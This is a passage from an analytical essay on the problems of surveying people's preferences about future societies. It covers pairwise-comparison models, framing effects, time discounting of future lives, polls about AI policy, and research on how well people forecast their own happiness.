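All of these methods assume that a person can answer each comparison on its own. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what happens when she can't. They consider how one person wants an automated decision rule to behave, such as one for allocating kidneys. In a local comparison, she says what the rule should do in a single case. But she may also have priorities about the rule as a whole. If she wants to save as many lives as possible, she can apply that priority to each case separately, but if she wants every group to receive a fair share, she can't, because what is fair in one case depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si call priorities of this second kind inseparable.

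In their simplest example, a rule must assign two equally valuable goods to two people, say, Ana and Ben. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one. She is asked who should get each good, without being told who will get the other. If Ben will get the other good, this one should go to Ana, and if Ana will get it, this one should go to Ben, so the two considerations cancel out. Suppose she also cares slightly about family, and Ana is her sister. Then family decides both of her answers, and a program that learns from them will conclude that she cares only about family and will give Ana both goods. If equality has 90 percent of the weight in her priorities and family 10 percent, the best rule scores 0.95 out of 1 by her own standards, and the learned rule scores 0.10.

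More answers wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that, when the considerations cancel exactly, answers to local comparisons are compatible with any weight on equality less than 100%. The proof assumes that the respondent treats all the possibilities for the other good alike. If she guesses that Ben will get the other good, she has an egalitarian reason to choose Ana, but the program still can't distinguish this from favouritism.

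Flanigan and Si do not discuss futures, but their second example, about proportional shares, is easy to adapt. The regions, buildings and figures here do not come from their paper. Suppose a country will have one new hospital and one new university by 2060. The North has 60 percent of the population and the South has 40 percent. Maria wants each region's share of the two institutions to be as close as possible to its share of the population, so she wants one in each region. A survey asks whether she prefers a future with the hospital in the North or in the South, and doesn't mention the university. Maria thinks it would be worse for the larger region to end up with nothing, so she picks the North. She picks the North again when a similar question asks about the university. A researcher who combines the two answers gets a future with both institutions in the North, which is not what Maria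 wants.

Describing both institutions at once would let Maria express what she wants, but the researcher's analysis could still miss it. In a conjoint experiment, Maria would favour profiles with one institution in each region. Moving the hospital to the North would make a profile better for her when the university is in the South and worse when it is in the North. Because the improvement is larger than the loss, the average effect favours the North, and the same is true of the university. A score that adds the two average effects would therefore still be highest with both institutions in the North.

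The remedy is to estimate an effect for the combination as well. That is easy with two features, but twenty features form 190 pairs, and fair shares among five regions or generations would involve more than pairs. Comparing whole futures lets people express priorities that depend on one another, which is an advantage over asking about one decision at a time. This advantage is lost if the description leaves out the other decisions or if the scoring method treats every feature separately.

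### Undecided answers

A person's priorities can also conflict. One of Flanigan and Si's examples is a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. Few people would be indifferent, but many would be unable to decide. By contrast, someone choosing whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no strong reason either way. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish these situations because it uses only the gap between two scores.

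Flanigan and Si keep the reasons for each option separate. A person whose weighted reasons come to 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B is torn, while a person whose reasons come to 0.05 and 0 hardly cares, even though the gap is 0.05 in both cases. In 18 of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

To test the effect of forcing answers, they simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when they were undecided. When undecided, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whichever candidate was most like themselves. A learning program that assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry answers misjudged the weights of the priorities by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. On average, the choices it recommended lost at most 2.6 percent of the value at stake,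 but in the worst case they lost between 17 and 39 percent. These worst-case losses matter if the weights will guide decisions quite unlike the ones in the survey.

Letting people say that they are undecided prevented these errors and, in one simulation with a moderate amount of indecision, also reduced the number of questions needed. A program that used such answers needed about 25 questions to bring its error below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2. A program that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons are either nearly balanced or weak. Having people specify which of the two was true made almost no difference.

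Throwing the undecided answers away worked worst in that simulation, leaving an error of 0.34. Real surveys also do this. For example, Salganik and Levy's model leaves out the "I can't decide" responses, which made up about a tenth of the total in New York. However, the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas real respondents may choose "I can't decide" to save effort. The program also chose each question for its usefulness, so a survey with random pairs might gain less from keeping the undecided answers. When the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything, forcing them to choose worked better.

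### The same question on another day

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people stick to their answers. They showed participants the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make the pairs less recognisable. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people departed from their usual answer at most 1 percent of the time when the choice was clear and 12 to 14 percent of the time when it was controversial. Only five participants never changed an answer.

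Participants changed their answers most when the two patients had similar scores, as Thurstone would have expected. His method even depends on some inconsistency, either within people or between them, because without it there are no percentages from which to calculate distances. But the method also requires the underlying scores to stay put while the answers fluctuate around them, and they may not. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two sessions by the same person led to the same prediction for about 80 percent of possible pairs, compared with 89 percent for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule. Models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. On this measure, participants resembled themselves on another day only a little more than they resembled strangers. (The true difference is probably bigger, because the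 models of different people drew on all of their sessions and were therefore less noisy.)

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. The models fitted to the least stable participants also became less accurate over time.

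If Maria changes her answer because she has thought more about the question, a researcher should use the later answer. If she was tired the second time, the earlier answer is better, and if she is just wavering, an average might be best. Her choices look the same in all three cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based only on choices are poor at showing how and why people's moral preferences change. Their participants were comparing patients described by eight features, and people are unlikely to be much steadier when comparing whole societies.

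### Preferences and mistakes

Telling whether tiredness or reflection changed Maria's mind is one case of a general problem. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a reward function R represents what people want by giving the value of each action in each situation. A planner p represents how well they pursue it by turning R into behaviour, written p(R). An observer sees only p(R).

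Suppose Maria always picks society A over society B. She may prefer A and choose well, prefer B and get every choice backwards, or have no preference and pick A out of habit. Each explanation fits all her answers, however many she gives. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs turns a program for "wants R and plans with p" into one for "wants the opposite of R and plans in the opposite way", so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, because a realistic account of human error is long and detailed. One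 example is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs whatever the person does.

In practice, the difficulty comes from plausible errors, since nobody seriously thinks that Maria gets every choice backwards. Some people who chose guaranteed jobs in the Global Dialogue may have liked them because they were familiar. One researcher might treat familiarity as part of what these people want, and another might treat it as a bias and correct for it. The two would get different scores from the same answers, and more answers of the same kind could not show which researcher was right. Asking people whether they endorse their first choice is sensible, but it helps only if the second answer is more trustworthy, which is itself an assumption.

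The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors are random and become rarer as the difference between two options grows. The close calls in Boerstler and colleagues' study fit this quite well, but the model doesn't allow for errors that push everyone in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions. Researchers can't get such assumptions from the choices alone, but they can state them openly and argue about them.

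### Prediction without inner scores

Someone who uses these models can reply that the models needn't describe anything in people's heads, because a score is useful if it predicts results. Researchers have used them to rank chess players and scientific journals, and nobody thinks that a journal contains a hidden number. The models from Boerstler and colleagues that matched about 90 percent of each participant's choices were random forests, a flexible statistical method that doesn't assign scores to patients. Flanigan and Si accept that exact numerical values for so many possible rules "probably don't even exist" within a person, but still think an approximate model can be worth having.

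This is a good defence of using scores to forecast answers. A minister who wants to know which of two described futures more people would choose can test the model on new pairs, as the researcher did with A and C, and use it if it predicts them well. The defence is weaker when the scores are used as a goal, because a model can predict answers for the wrong reasons. A program could correctly predict everything the egalitarian says about who should get each good and still give both goods to Ana.

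## When the wording changes the answer

A model fitted to people's choices can often predict their answers to more questions of the same kind, but perhaps only if the wording stays the same. Suppose 60 percent of respondents choose society A over society B after reading that a tenth of B's population owns nearly all the machines, but 70 percent choose A after reading instead that nine in ten people in B own almost none. The researcher then has two sets of scores for the same two societies. Surveying more people would make both sets more precise but wouldn't show her which one to use.

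### What counts as a framing effect

By a strict definition, a shift like this one is a framing effect only if the two descriptions are equivalent, meaning they fit exactly the same societies. To show a framing effect, a researcher must give equivalent descriptions to similar groups of people and ask both groups the same question with the same options.

Rewording a question often adds information. Suppose a new description of society A includes the fact that the agency licensing machines turns down half of all applications. Someone who stops choosing A after reading this has learned something about A, and we should expect such facts to change some people's minds. Rewording can also change the options. If a survey compares society A with the present day instead of with society B, Maria can prefer A to B and the present to A without contradicting herself.

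The standard example of a true framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 Americans and that the country had to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of them, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

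Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by what people compare the outcomes with. People who read "saved" compare them with 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" compare them with no deaths and see each death as a loss. Each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the sure programme attractive. Likewise, 400 certain deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble attractive.

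Each student saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how many would have changed their answers under the other wording. If the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent would have, because the share choosing the sure programme fell by 50 points. The figure could be as high as 94 percent if many students would have switched in the opposite direction.

Even in this example, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. The students were told to treat the estimates as exact, which should have ruled out that reading, but the example shows how hard it is to write two descriptions that differ only in wording. It is harder still with a paragraph about life in 2060, because readers have many more chances to find a difference in meaning.

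### How many future lives equal one present life?

Many comparisons of futures require people to weigh those alive now against those who will live later. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports a survey of about 3,000 households that measured how much weight Americans give to later lives. In a typical question, a government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes against pollution. One would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers, the researchers estimated that the median respondent considered saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years, equivalent to saving one today. Forty-seven percent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 a century later.

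The respondents' reasons suggest that many were not weighing lives. In one of the surveys, Cropper and colleagues asked those who always chose the present to explain why. About 32 percent said that one should live day by day, but 31 percent expected technology to provide other ways of saving people in the future, and 15 percent said the future was uncertain. The last two groups doubted that the later programme would make as much difference as the question stipulated. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that respondents who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question.

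In a 2003 study, Shane Frederick tried different ways of asking 401 people about future lives. Many of the versions revealed no preference for the present generation. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them, which offered two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The second would save 100 in that generation and 100 in each of the next two, and 80 percent of respondents chose it.

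That result is hard to reconcile with a weight of one-sixth on lives 25 years away. Someone who used that weight for her children's generation, and the same or less for her grandchildren's, would value the second programme at no more than 100 + 17 + 17 = 134 present lives, so she would choose the first programme, which saves 300. If the median American used such weights, at least half of Frederick's respondents should have chosen the first programme, but only a fifth did.

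Frederick changed the options, though, so this is not a framing effect by the strict definition. His second programme divides the lives equally, and a person may like equal shares for their own sake, as the egalitarian did when dividing two goods between Ana and Ben. Such a person could still value a single future life less than a present one. "Your children's generation" also brings to mind particular people, many of them already born, rather than the date suggested by "25 years from now". It is unclear which question, if either, comes closer to the truth.

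The equal split found in one small American study has support from Britain. Graham and colleagues asked similar questions of a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults, some about saving lives and others about preventing disastrous floods. Each question offered three policies with different benefits for the respondent's generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation. Politicians would conclude from this survey that the public wants to protect its descendants, but from Cropper and colleagues' that it is willing to sacrifice dozens of them for one person today.

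Money is a neater example, because researchers can ask about the same exchange in both directions. *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes an experiment in which people said what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000. When people said what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50. The first answer implies that a future dollar is worth a hundredth of a present one, an annual discount rate of about 17 percent. The second implies that it is worth half, a rate of about 2 percent. In theory, neither question is more correct, so researchers have no obvious reason to prefer one result.

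Frederick and colleagues also found that estimates of people's discount rates varied enormously across several decades of studies and showed no sign of converging. They suspect that much of the apparent impatience is something else, such as doubt that the later reward will arrive. Some methods may even encourage impatience, because respondents who face a series of choices between a small reward now and a larger one later may infer that they ought to demand extra for waiting.

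If participants' doubts about the future may be affecting their answers, a researcher can try stating the odds. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to choose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people who would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, with a probability between 0 and 100 percent. Participants chose the future more often as the probability rose, but they demanded a higher probability when the beneficiaries were further away. They may have valued more distant people less, or they may not have believed the stated odds, since nobody can be 90 percent sure of saving ten people in the year 102,000. Frederick and colleagues have the same doubt about experiments that promise a delayed reward with certainty.

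People can also say directly how far their concern extends. In a survey described in The Conversation (2026), Americans saw a list of the present generation and the next fifty, and marked which deserved moral concern. On average they extended at least some concern to about 28 generations, or 700 years. People can have some concern for a generation and still give it very little weight, so this doesn't contradict the exchange rate of 45 to one. The average falls near the middle of the list, and a list of 500 generations might have produced a larger number.

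An objective for 2060 or 2160 must give some weight to the people who will be alive then. Depending on the question asked, these studies support anything from equal weight to a few percent.

### Which life is the current one?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, and they wouldn't be able to tell that the experiences weren't real. Most people say they would not plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that people want more from life than pleasant experiences. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could stay or return to their real lives. When he gave no details about their real lives, 46 percent said they would stay. The share was 87 percent when the real life was in a maximum-security prison,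 and 50 percent when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

If people refused Nozick's machine mainly because they valued reality, most should have wanted to leave De Brigard's, especially for Monaco. De Brigard suggests that people are instead attached to whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. Dan Weijers tested this further in a 2014 study, in which 84 percent refused Nozick's original machine. When he removed the current life from the story by asking what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his time in a machine and half in reality, opinion was divided almost evenly.

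The stories differ in what a person has to give up, so the different answers need not be a framing effect, even though the choice is always between a real life and a simulated one. Plugging into Nozick's machine means leaving one's family, while unplugging from De Brigard's means losing everyone one has ever known, simulated or not. A woman who most wants to keep the people she loves would refuse both to plug in and to unplug, and she would be consistent. De Brigard's students may have been unreasonably attached to the familiar, or they may have had good reasons to stay where they were.

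The same problem arises in surveys about work, since the guaranteed jobs in the Global Dialogue were closer to what participants knew than the guaranteed income was. A reversed survey could describe a country in 2060 that has had a guaranteed income for thirty years, with clubs, friendships and daily routines built around free time. It could then ask whether the country should replace the income with guaranteed jobs. If the majority for jobs disappeared, the original 52 percent would reflect the difficulty of leaving a familiar society more than people's views about which society is better to live in.

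### Apparent contradictions in AI surveys

Participants in the eighth Global Dialogue gave seemingly contradictory answers to two questions. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services, such as healthcare and housing, and 10 percent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and 9 percent chose government grants or better public services. If the same people answered both questions, at least 57 percent of them chose cash from the fund but not for their community.

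The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that distrust of public institutions is the reason, which is plausible, since nearly half the participants named corruption as a concern about such a fund. But the questions differ in other ways too. One is about what people in the respondent's community should receive, while the other is about how a particular organisation should deliver it around the world. A person could reasonably want free clinics in her town and still doubt that a global fund would run clinics well in sixty countries. A researcher could test the role of distrust by keeping the clinics and the town the same and varying only who runs the clinics, such as the national government, the town council or an independent charity.

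Fathom found a similar contrast in its 2026 poll of 2,036 Americans. When the question mentioned no drawbacks, 83 percent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until its risks are better understood. But when respondents had to choose between two things they might want, international coordination on AGI and full American control over the country's AI, coordination led by only 49 percent to 41 percent. The two answers are compatible, because a person can want her own government to slow AGI down and oppose giving other countries a say in how.

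Another pair of results from the poll comes closer to a framing effect. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when the question stated that the United States would have to cede control. The two versions are not strictly equivalent, because other countries might agree to cooperate on American terms. Respondents who had imagined that arrangement learned something from the extra words. But if respondents who already assumed that cooperation involves giving up some control changed their answers, it was because the question drew their attention to a drawback they knew about. The 13-point drop probably includes people of both kinds.

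None of these comparisons is a pure framing effect, so the answers may be consistent once we know what people took the questions to mean. But we can't treat the 83 percent support for slowing AGI as support for an international treaty, and an objective that gives heavy weight to "public services" could go wrong if it doesn't specify who provides them.

### More detail and different facts

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 experiment by the website Clearer Thinking that tested whether longer descriptions change people's answers. The 403 American participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, including job losses, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. A random half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem. The other half also read a longer description with examples, some of them alarming. The description of superintelligence,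 for instance, warned that losing control of it could end all life on Earth.

The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra detail is unlikely to skew such surveys much. That may be right, but the experiment cannot rule out an effect twice as large, since a margin of error around 0.14 that includes zero also includes 0.28. The average might also hide larger changes for particular problems. And the examples mostly illustrated dangers that the definitions had already named, so the short and long versions pushed readers in the same direction.

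Facts that point in different directions have much larger effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into groups that read a favourable text about AI and the environment, an unfavourable one, or nothing. The favourable text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by far more if combined with other measures. The unfavourable text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

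On a scale from −100 to +100, people who read nothing rated AI's future effect on the environment at about +9. Reading a favourable text raised this rating by 21 points, and reading an unfavourable one lowered it by 29. Opinions about policy moved less. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was +42 among those who read nothing. It rose by 5 points after the unfavourable text and fell by 4 after the favourable one, although the fall could be due to chance. Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15 points after the favourable text, which was mostly about buildings. Whether the text credited a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

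Brodeur and colleagues call their texts positive and negative "framing", as many researchers in political communication would. Under the strict definition, the texts aren't framing, because they gave people different information. A reader who becomes more pessimistic after learning about Ireland's electricity is behaving sensibly. The danger for scenario surveys is that a designer can push people 50 points apart using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include. Any description of a future involves such choices, however neutral its language.

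The participants also seem to have had few settled opinions before reading the texts. Those who read nothing rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment at 49 out of 100, and those who read any of the texts rated theirs 4 to 5 points lower. A few sentences of information apparently made people realise how little they knew. In the Clearer Thinking study, three-quarters of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, which may be another reason why more detail had so little effect there.

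### Was there a preference to find?

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are closely associated with the idea that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of winning a small amount and the other with a lower chance of winning more. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Since choosing and pricing are both supposed to show which bet a person values more, it is hard to say which bet these people preferred.

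In its strongest form, the argument from such reversals runs as follows:

1. If a person already prefers one outcome to another, she will choose it under every equivalent description.
2. Equivalent descriptions sometimes lead people to opposite choices.
3. So in those cases, there was no preference to find before the question was asked.

If this is correct, a survey of futures can fail in a way that larger samples and better statistics would not fix. The researcher would be measuring preferences that her question had created, and a different question would have created different ones.

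Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie reject the second premise for many supposed framing effects, because logically equivalent descriptions can still give people different information. In one of their experiments, published in 2006, participants saw a full cup and an empty one, and half the water was poured from the first into the second. When asked for the "half-empty" cup, participants tended to hand over the one that had been full. This was reasonable, since people do tend to call a cup "half-empty" when it used to hold more. Listeners can learn something about the background or the speaker's opinion from which of two equivalent phrases the speaker chooses.

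Similarly, a respondent who reads that nine people in ten own almost none of the machines may infer that ownership used to be more widespread, or that the author considers the current distribution unfair. In the earlier formula, the wording changes P(w | d), her guess about which society the author has in mind, but not u(w). She may therefore have had a preference all along. But if the survey software picked the phrase at random, her inference was mistaken, even though it would have been sensible in conversation, and her answer doesn't tell us what she would choose given the facts without the hint.

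The first premise is weak in a different way because people make mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 percent of the students. This pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When another group saw the combined amounts, everyone chose the better pair.

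The first group preferred more money to less, but they didn't add up the amounts. So a reversal can happen because people don't see the overall outcome of each option, and a clearer description can then reveal a preference they already had.

Someone who accepts the argument can limit the first premise to people who have noticed that the descriptions are equivalent. This fits the disease problem better. Once a student sees that saving 200 people means letting 400 die, she can't decide whether to gamble by doing more arithmetic. If she still feels drawn to the sure programme under one description and to the gamble under the other, it is doubtful that she had a preference between them. But the experiment doesn't show how many students were in this position, and it gives no reason to think that it included those who would have answered the same way under both descriptions.

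The economist Charles Plott offers a more optimistic explanation. In 1979 he and David Grether repeated the betting experiments with real money, expecting the reversals to disappear, but the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice. In his account, their first answers are impulsive, and become more consistent as they repeat a decision, see the results and have something to gain by choosing well. This seems right for buying groceries, and perhaps for betting. It helps little with society A, because nobody can choose it, live there until 2060 and then come back to choose again. Repetition without results may not be enough, since the people who judged the same pairs of kidney patients for two weeks kept changing their answers to the hard ones. Even if practice produces stable answers, people may have formed their preferences through it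 rather than discovered them.

Exposure to rival descriptions is easier to arrange. In experiments published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman gave people problems like the one about the disease and showed some of them the opposite wording as well. This greatly weakened the framing effects and often eliminated them. In public debate, supporters and opponents of a policy usually describe it differently, so voters may be less influenced by a single phrase than students filling in a questionnaire. But some of the consistency could come from people noticing that the problem had been reworded and not wanting to contradict themselves. The rival descriptions also have to reach the same people, which did not happen in the experiment on AI and the environment.

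Finally, some majorities have held under every wording tried so far. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI research and mentioned that technology leaders disagreed about it. An estimated 51 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. The polling company YouGov had earlier asked about a pause in three ways and found 58 to 61 percent in favour. The level of support varied with the wording, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one every time. Likewise, in Fathom's poll, 87 percent still considered it important to hold companies accountable for harm caused by AI when the question added that this would create liability risks.

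Other opinions are much less stable. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31 percent expected the reverse. A few months earlier, Monmouth University found only 9 percent expecting more good and 41 percent expecting more harm. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves and offered fewer answer options. The polls also used different samples, so we can't be sure how much of the gap came from the description. But an objective that depended on whether the public expects AI to do more good than harm would have reversed between the two polls.

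The argument that preferences are constructed is therefore strongest against particular comparisons, and it doesn't show that people never have preferences about the future. A preference formed while answering can still be valuable, because people often work out what they want only when they have to decide, for instance when choosing a career. Researchers mainly need to know whether people would reach the same conclusion from another fair description of the same options.

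### Testing a choice under several wordings

The researcher first needs descriptions that are equivalent in practice as well as in logic. She could give the same list of facts about societies A and B to people who favour A and people who favour B, and ask each group to write a description from it. She could then show each description to a separate group of readers and ask what they assume about matters it doesn't mention, such as wages, crime or the right to emigrate. If readers of one description expect much higher wages than readers of the other, the wording conveys information, and she should state the wages in both.

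She should then assign the versions to respondents at random and keep everything else the same, including the question and whether people see the societies side by side or one at a time. She needs larger samples than the disease experiment, where the difference was 50 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, she needs about 400 people per version. For a difference of 5 points she needs about 1,600, or 6,400 people for four versions of a single comparison. She would therefore be able to test only the comparisons that matter most, such as those between the highest-scoring futures.

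Two versions of a question can produce the same totals even when the wording changes individual answers, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers should therefore give some respondents a different version a few weeks later and give others the same version again, since people also change their minds when the wording stays the same. If 13 percent switch with the same wording and 20 percent switch with different wording, the change in wording accounts for roughly 7 percentage points.

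The researcher also has to decide in advance what would count as passing. Requiring society A to win under every version by more than the margin of error is better than requiring only that no significant difference be found between versions, because a small survey would easily pass the second test. If A gets 60, 58 and 55 percent from large samples, it passes, and she can report that its lead is between 10 and 20 points. If it gets 60, 58 and 44 percent, she should leave the two societies unranked. Averaging these three results would give A a majority of 54 percent, but this figure would depend on how many versions of each kind she wrote.

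## Described futures and lived ones

Society A could win under every wording and still disappoint the people who end up living in it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the value that a person's choices show an outcome has for her, from experienced utility, the value she feels while living through it. The scores discussed so far measure decision utility, since they depend on what Maria chooses and not on what her life in society A would be like. To measure experienced utility, a researcher would have to ask her how she felt at many moments while she lived in A and average the answers.

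A future that people choose from a description can go badly for them in three ways. The description may be false, as when the machines of society A need so much supervision that people work thirty hours a week instead of fifteen. The description may be true but leave people with the wrong picture, as when Maria does work fifteen hours but had imagined summer afternoons by a lake, not wet Tuesdays when her friends are busy. Or living in society A may change Maria, so that after ten years she judges it by different standards than when she chose it.

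If a description is false, the forecast behind it was wrong, and surveying people more carefully cannot correct it. Respondents can also picture a future wrongly, and psychologists have tried to measure these errors. The person judging may also change over time, which need not be an error, and no measurement can show whether the earlier or the later Maria should decide.

### Imagining another life

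Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, wanted to know how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. Since nobody could check such predictions, they compared two existing climates. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

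After adjustment for demographic differences, the satisfaction of students in the two regions differed by only 0.01 points. But students who imagined someone else expected Californians to be happier. Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points and Californians predicted 0.64.

The students were right about the weather, since Californians were about four points more satisfied with their winters. But weather seems to matter little when people assess their own lives. Schkade and Kahneman explain the mistake as a focusing illusion, in which people overestimate the effect of whatever they focus on. People who compare two places focus on differences that residents spend little time thinking about.

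A description of a society draws attention to the features it lists, which for society A are working hours, equal shares and the agency that licenses machines. An inhabitant might spend most of a day thinking about her bad back, her son's teacher and a quarrel with her brother, all of which could be the same in society B. A longer description would not necessarily help, because it would mostly list more differences. However, two societies can differ in things that fill the whole day, such as hunger or war, whereas students lead similar lives in Ohio and Los Angeles. Schkade and Kahneman note that the focusing illusion is less serious when people focus on things that really are important.

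Serious illness is a harder test because it changes much more of a person's life than the weather does. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week. They paired each patient with a healthy person of the same race and sex and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random, usually once every ninety minutes, and recorded their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, everyone read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their mood would be if they lived it. The patients also estimated their mood if they had never been ill.

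| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Predicted for a life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Predicted for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients mostly felt good. The small difference in recorded mood between the two groups could be due to chance. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of research on how people predict their feelings, concludes that people judge very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, so dialysis seems to be a rare exception.

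Riis and colleagues could not rule out that "slightly pleasant" means something different to a person who is often unwell, though they doubt it. Only 35 percent of the eligible patients took part, but those who declined reported about the same average mood.

The patients were wrong too. They thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill, yet the healthy people were hardly happier than the patients. People who live in society A in 2060 could be equally mistaken about society B, so we could not fully rely on their answer if we asked whether they would rather have B.

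These findings suggest that respondents will be too pessimistic about futures that involve a loss, such as a country without private cars. But a researcher can't correct for this by shrinking every predicted effect by the same amount. In *Hedonic adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) reviewed how people get used to circumstances such as imprisonment, bereavement and new wealth, and found that some conditions help people adapt while others hinder them. People adapt poorly to noise, for example.

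### Choosing side by side, living in one

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) identify a source of error in comparison itself. People usually see several options at once when they choose (joint evaluation), but those who live with the result usually have only one in front of them (single evaluation). Anyone comparing 160 with 240 can see that 240 is more, but people who see only 160 can often tell only whether it is good or bad, because they have no clear sense of how good it is.

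In one experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four levels of sales together and rated how happy they would feel at each, from 1 to 9. Four other groups saw one level each.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all levels shown together | Happiness, one level shown |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
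| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who saw all the sales levels thought that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would raise their happiness by more than five points. Among students who saw only one level, the difference was less than one point. The difference between no sales and some sales was large in both groups. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as more or fewer copies, but usually not differences of kind, such as success or failure.

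Nobody in this experiment actually sold a book. In another, students in China wrote about an event in their lives while eating chocolate. Some students chose between writing about a failure with a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success with a 5-gram one, and 65 percent of them chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one of the options without a choice. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success rated the experience at 2.4, and those who wrote about a failure rated it at −0.7. The size of the chocolate made no clear difference to how much they enjoyed the experience.

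Another group chose for other students, with instructions to make them as happy as possible, and 65 percent also chose the failure. Anyone who ranks societies for the people of 2060 is in a similar position, because many of those people will never have considered the alternatives.

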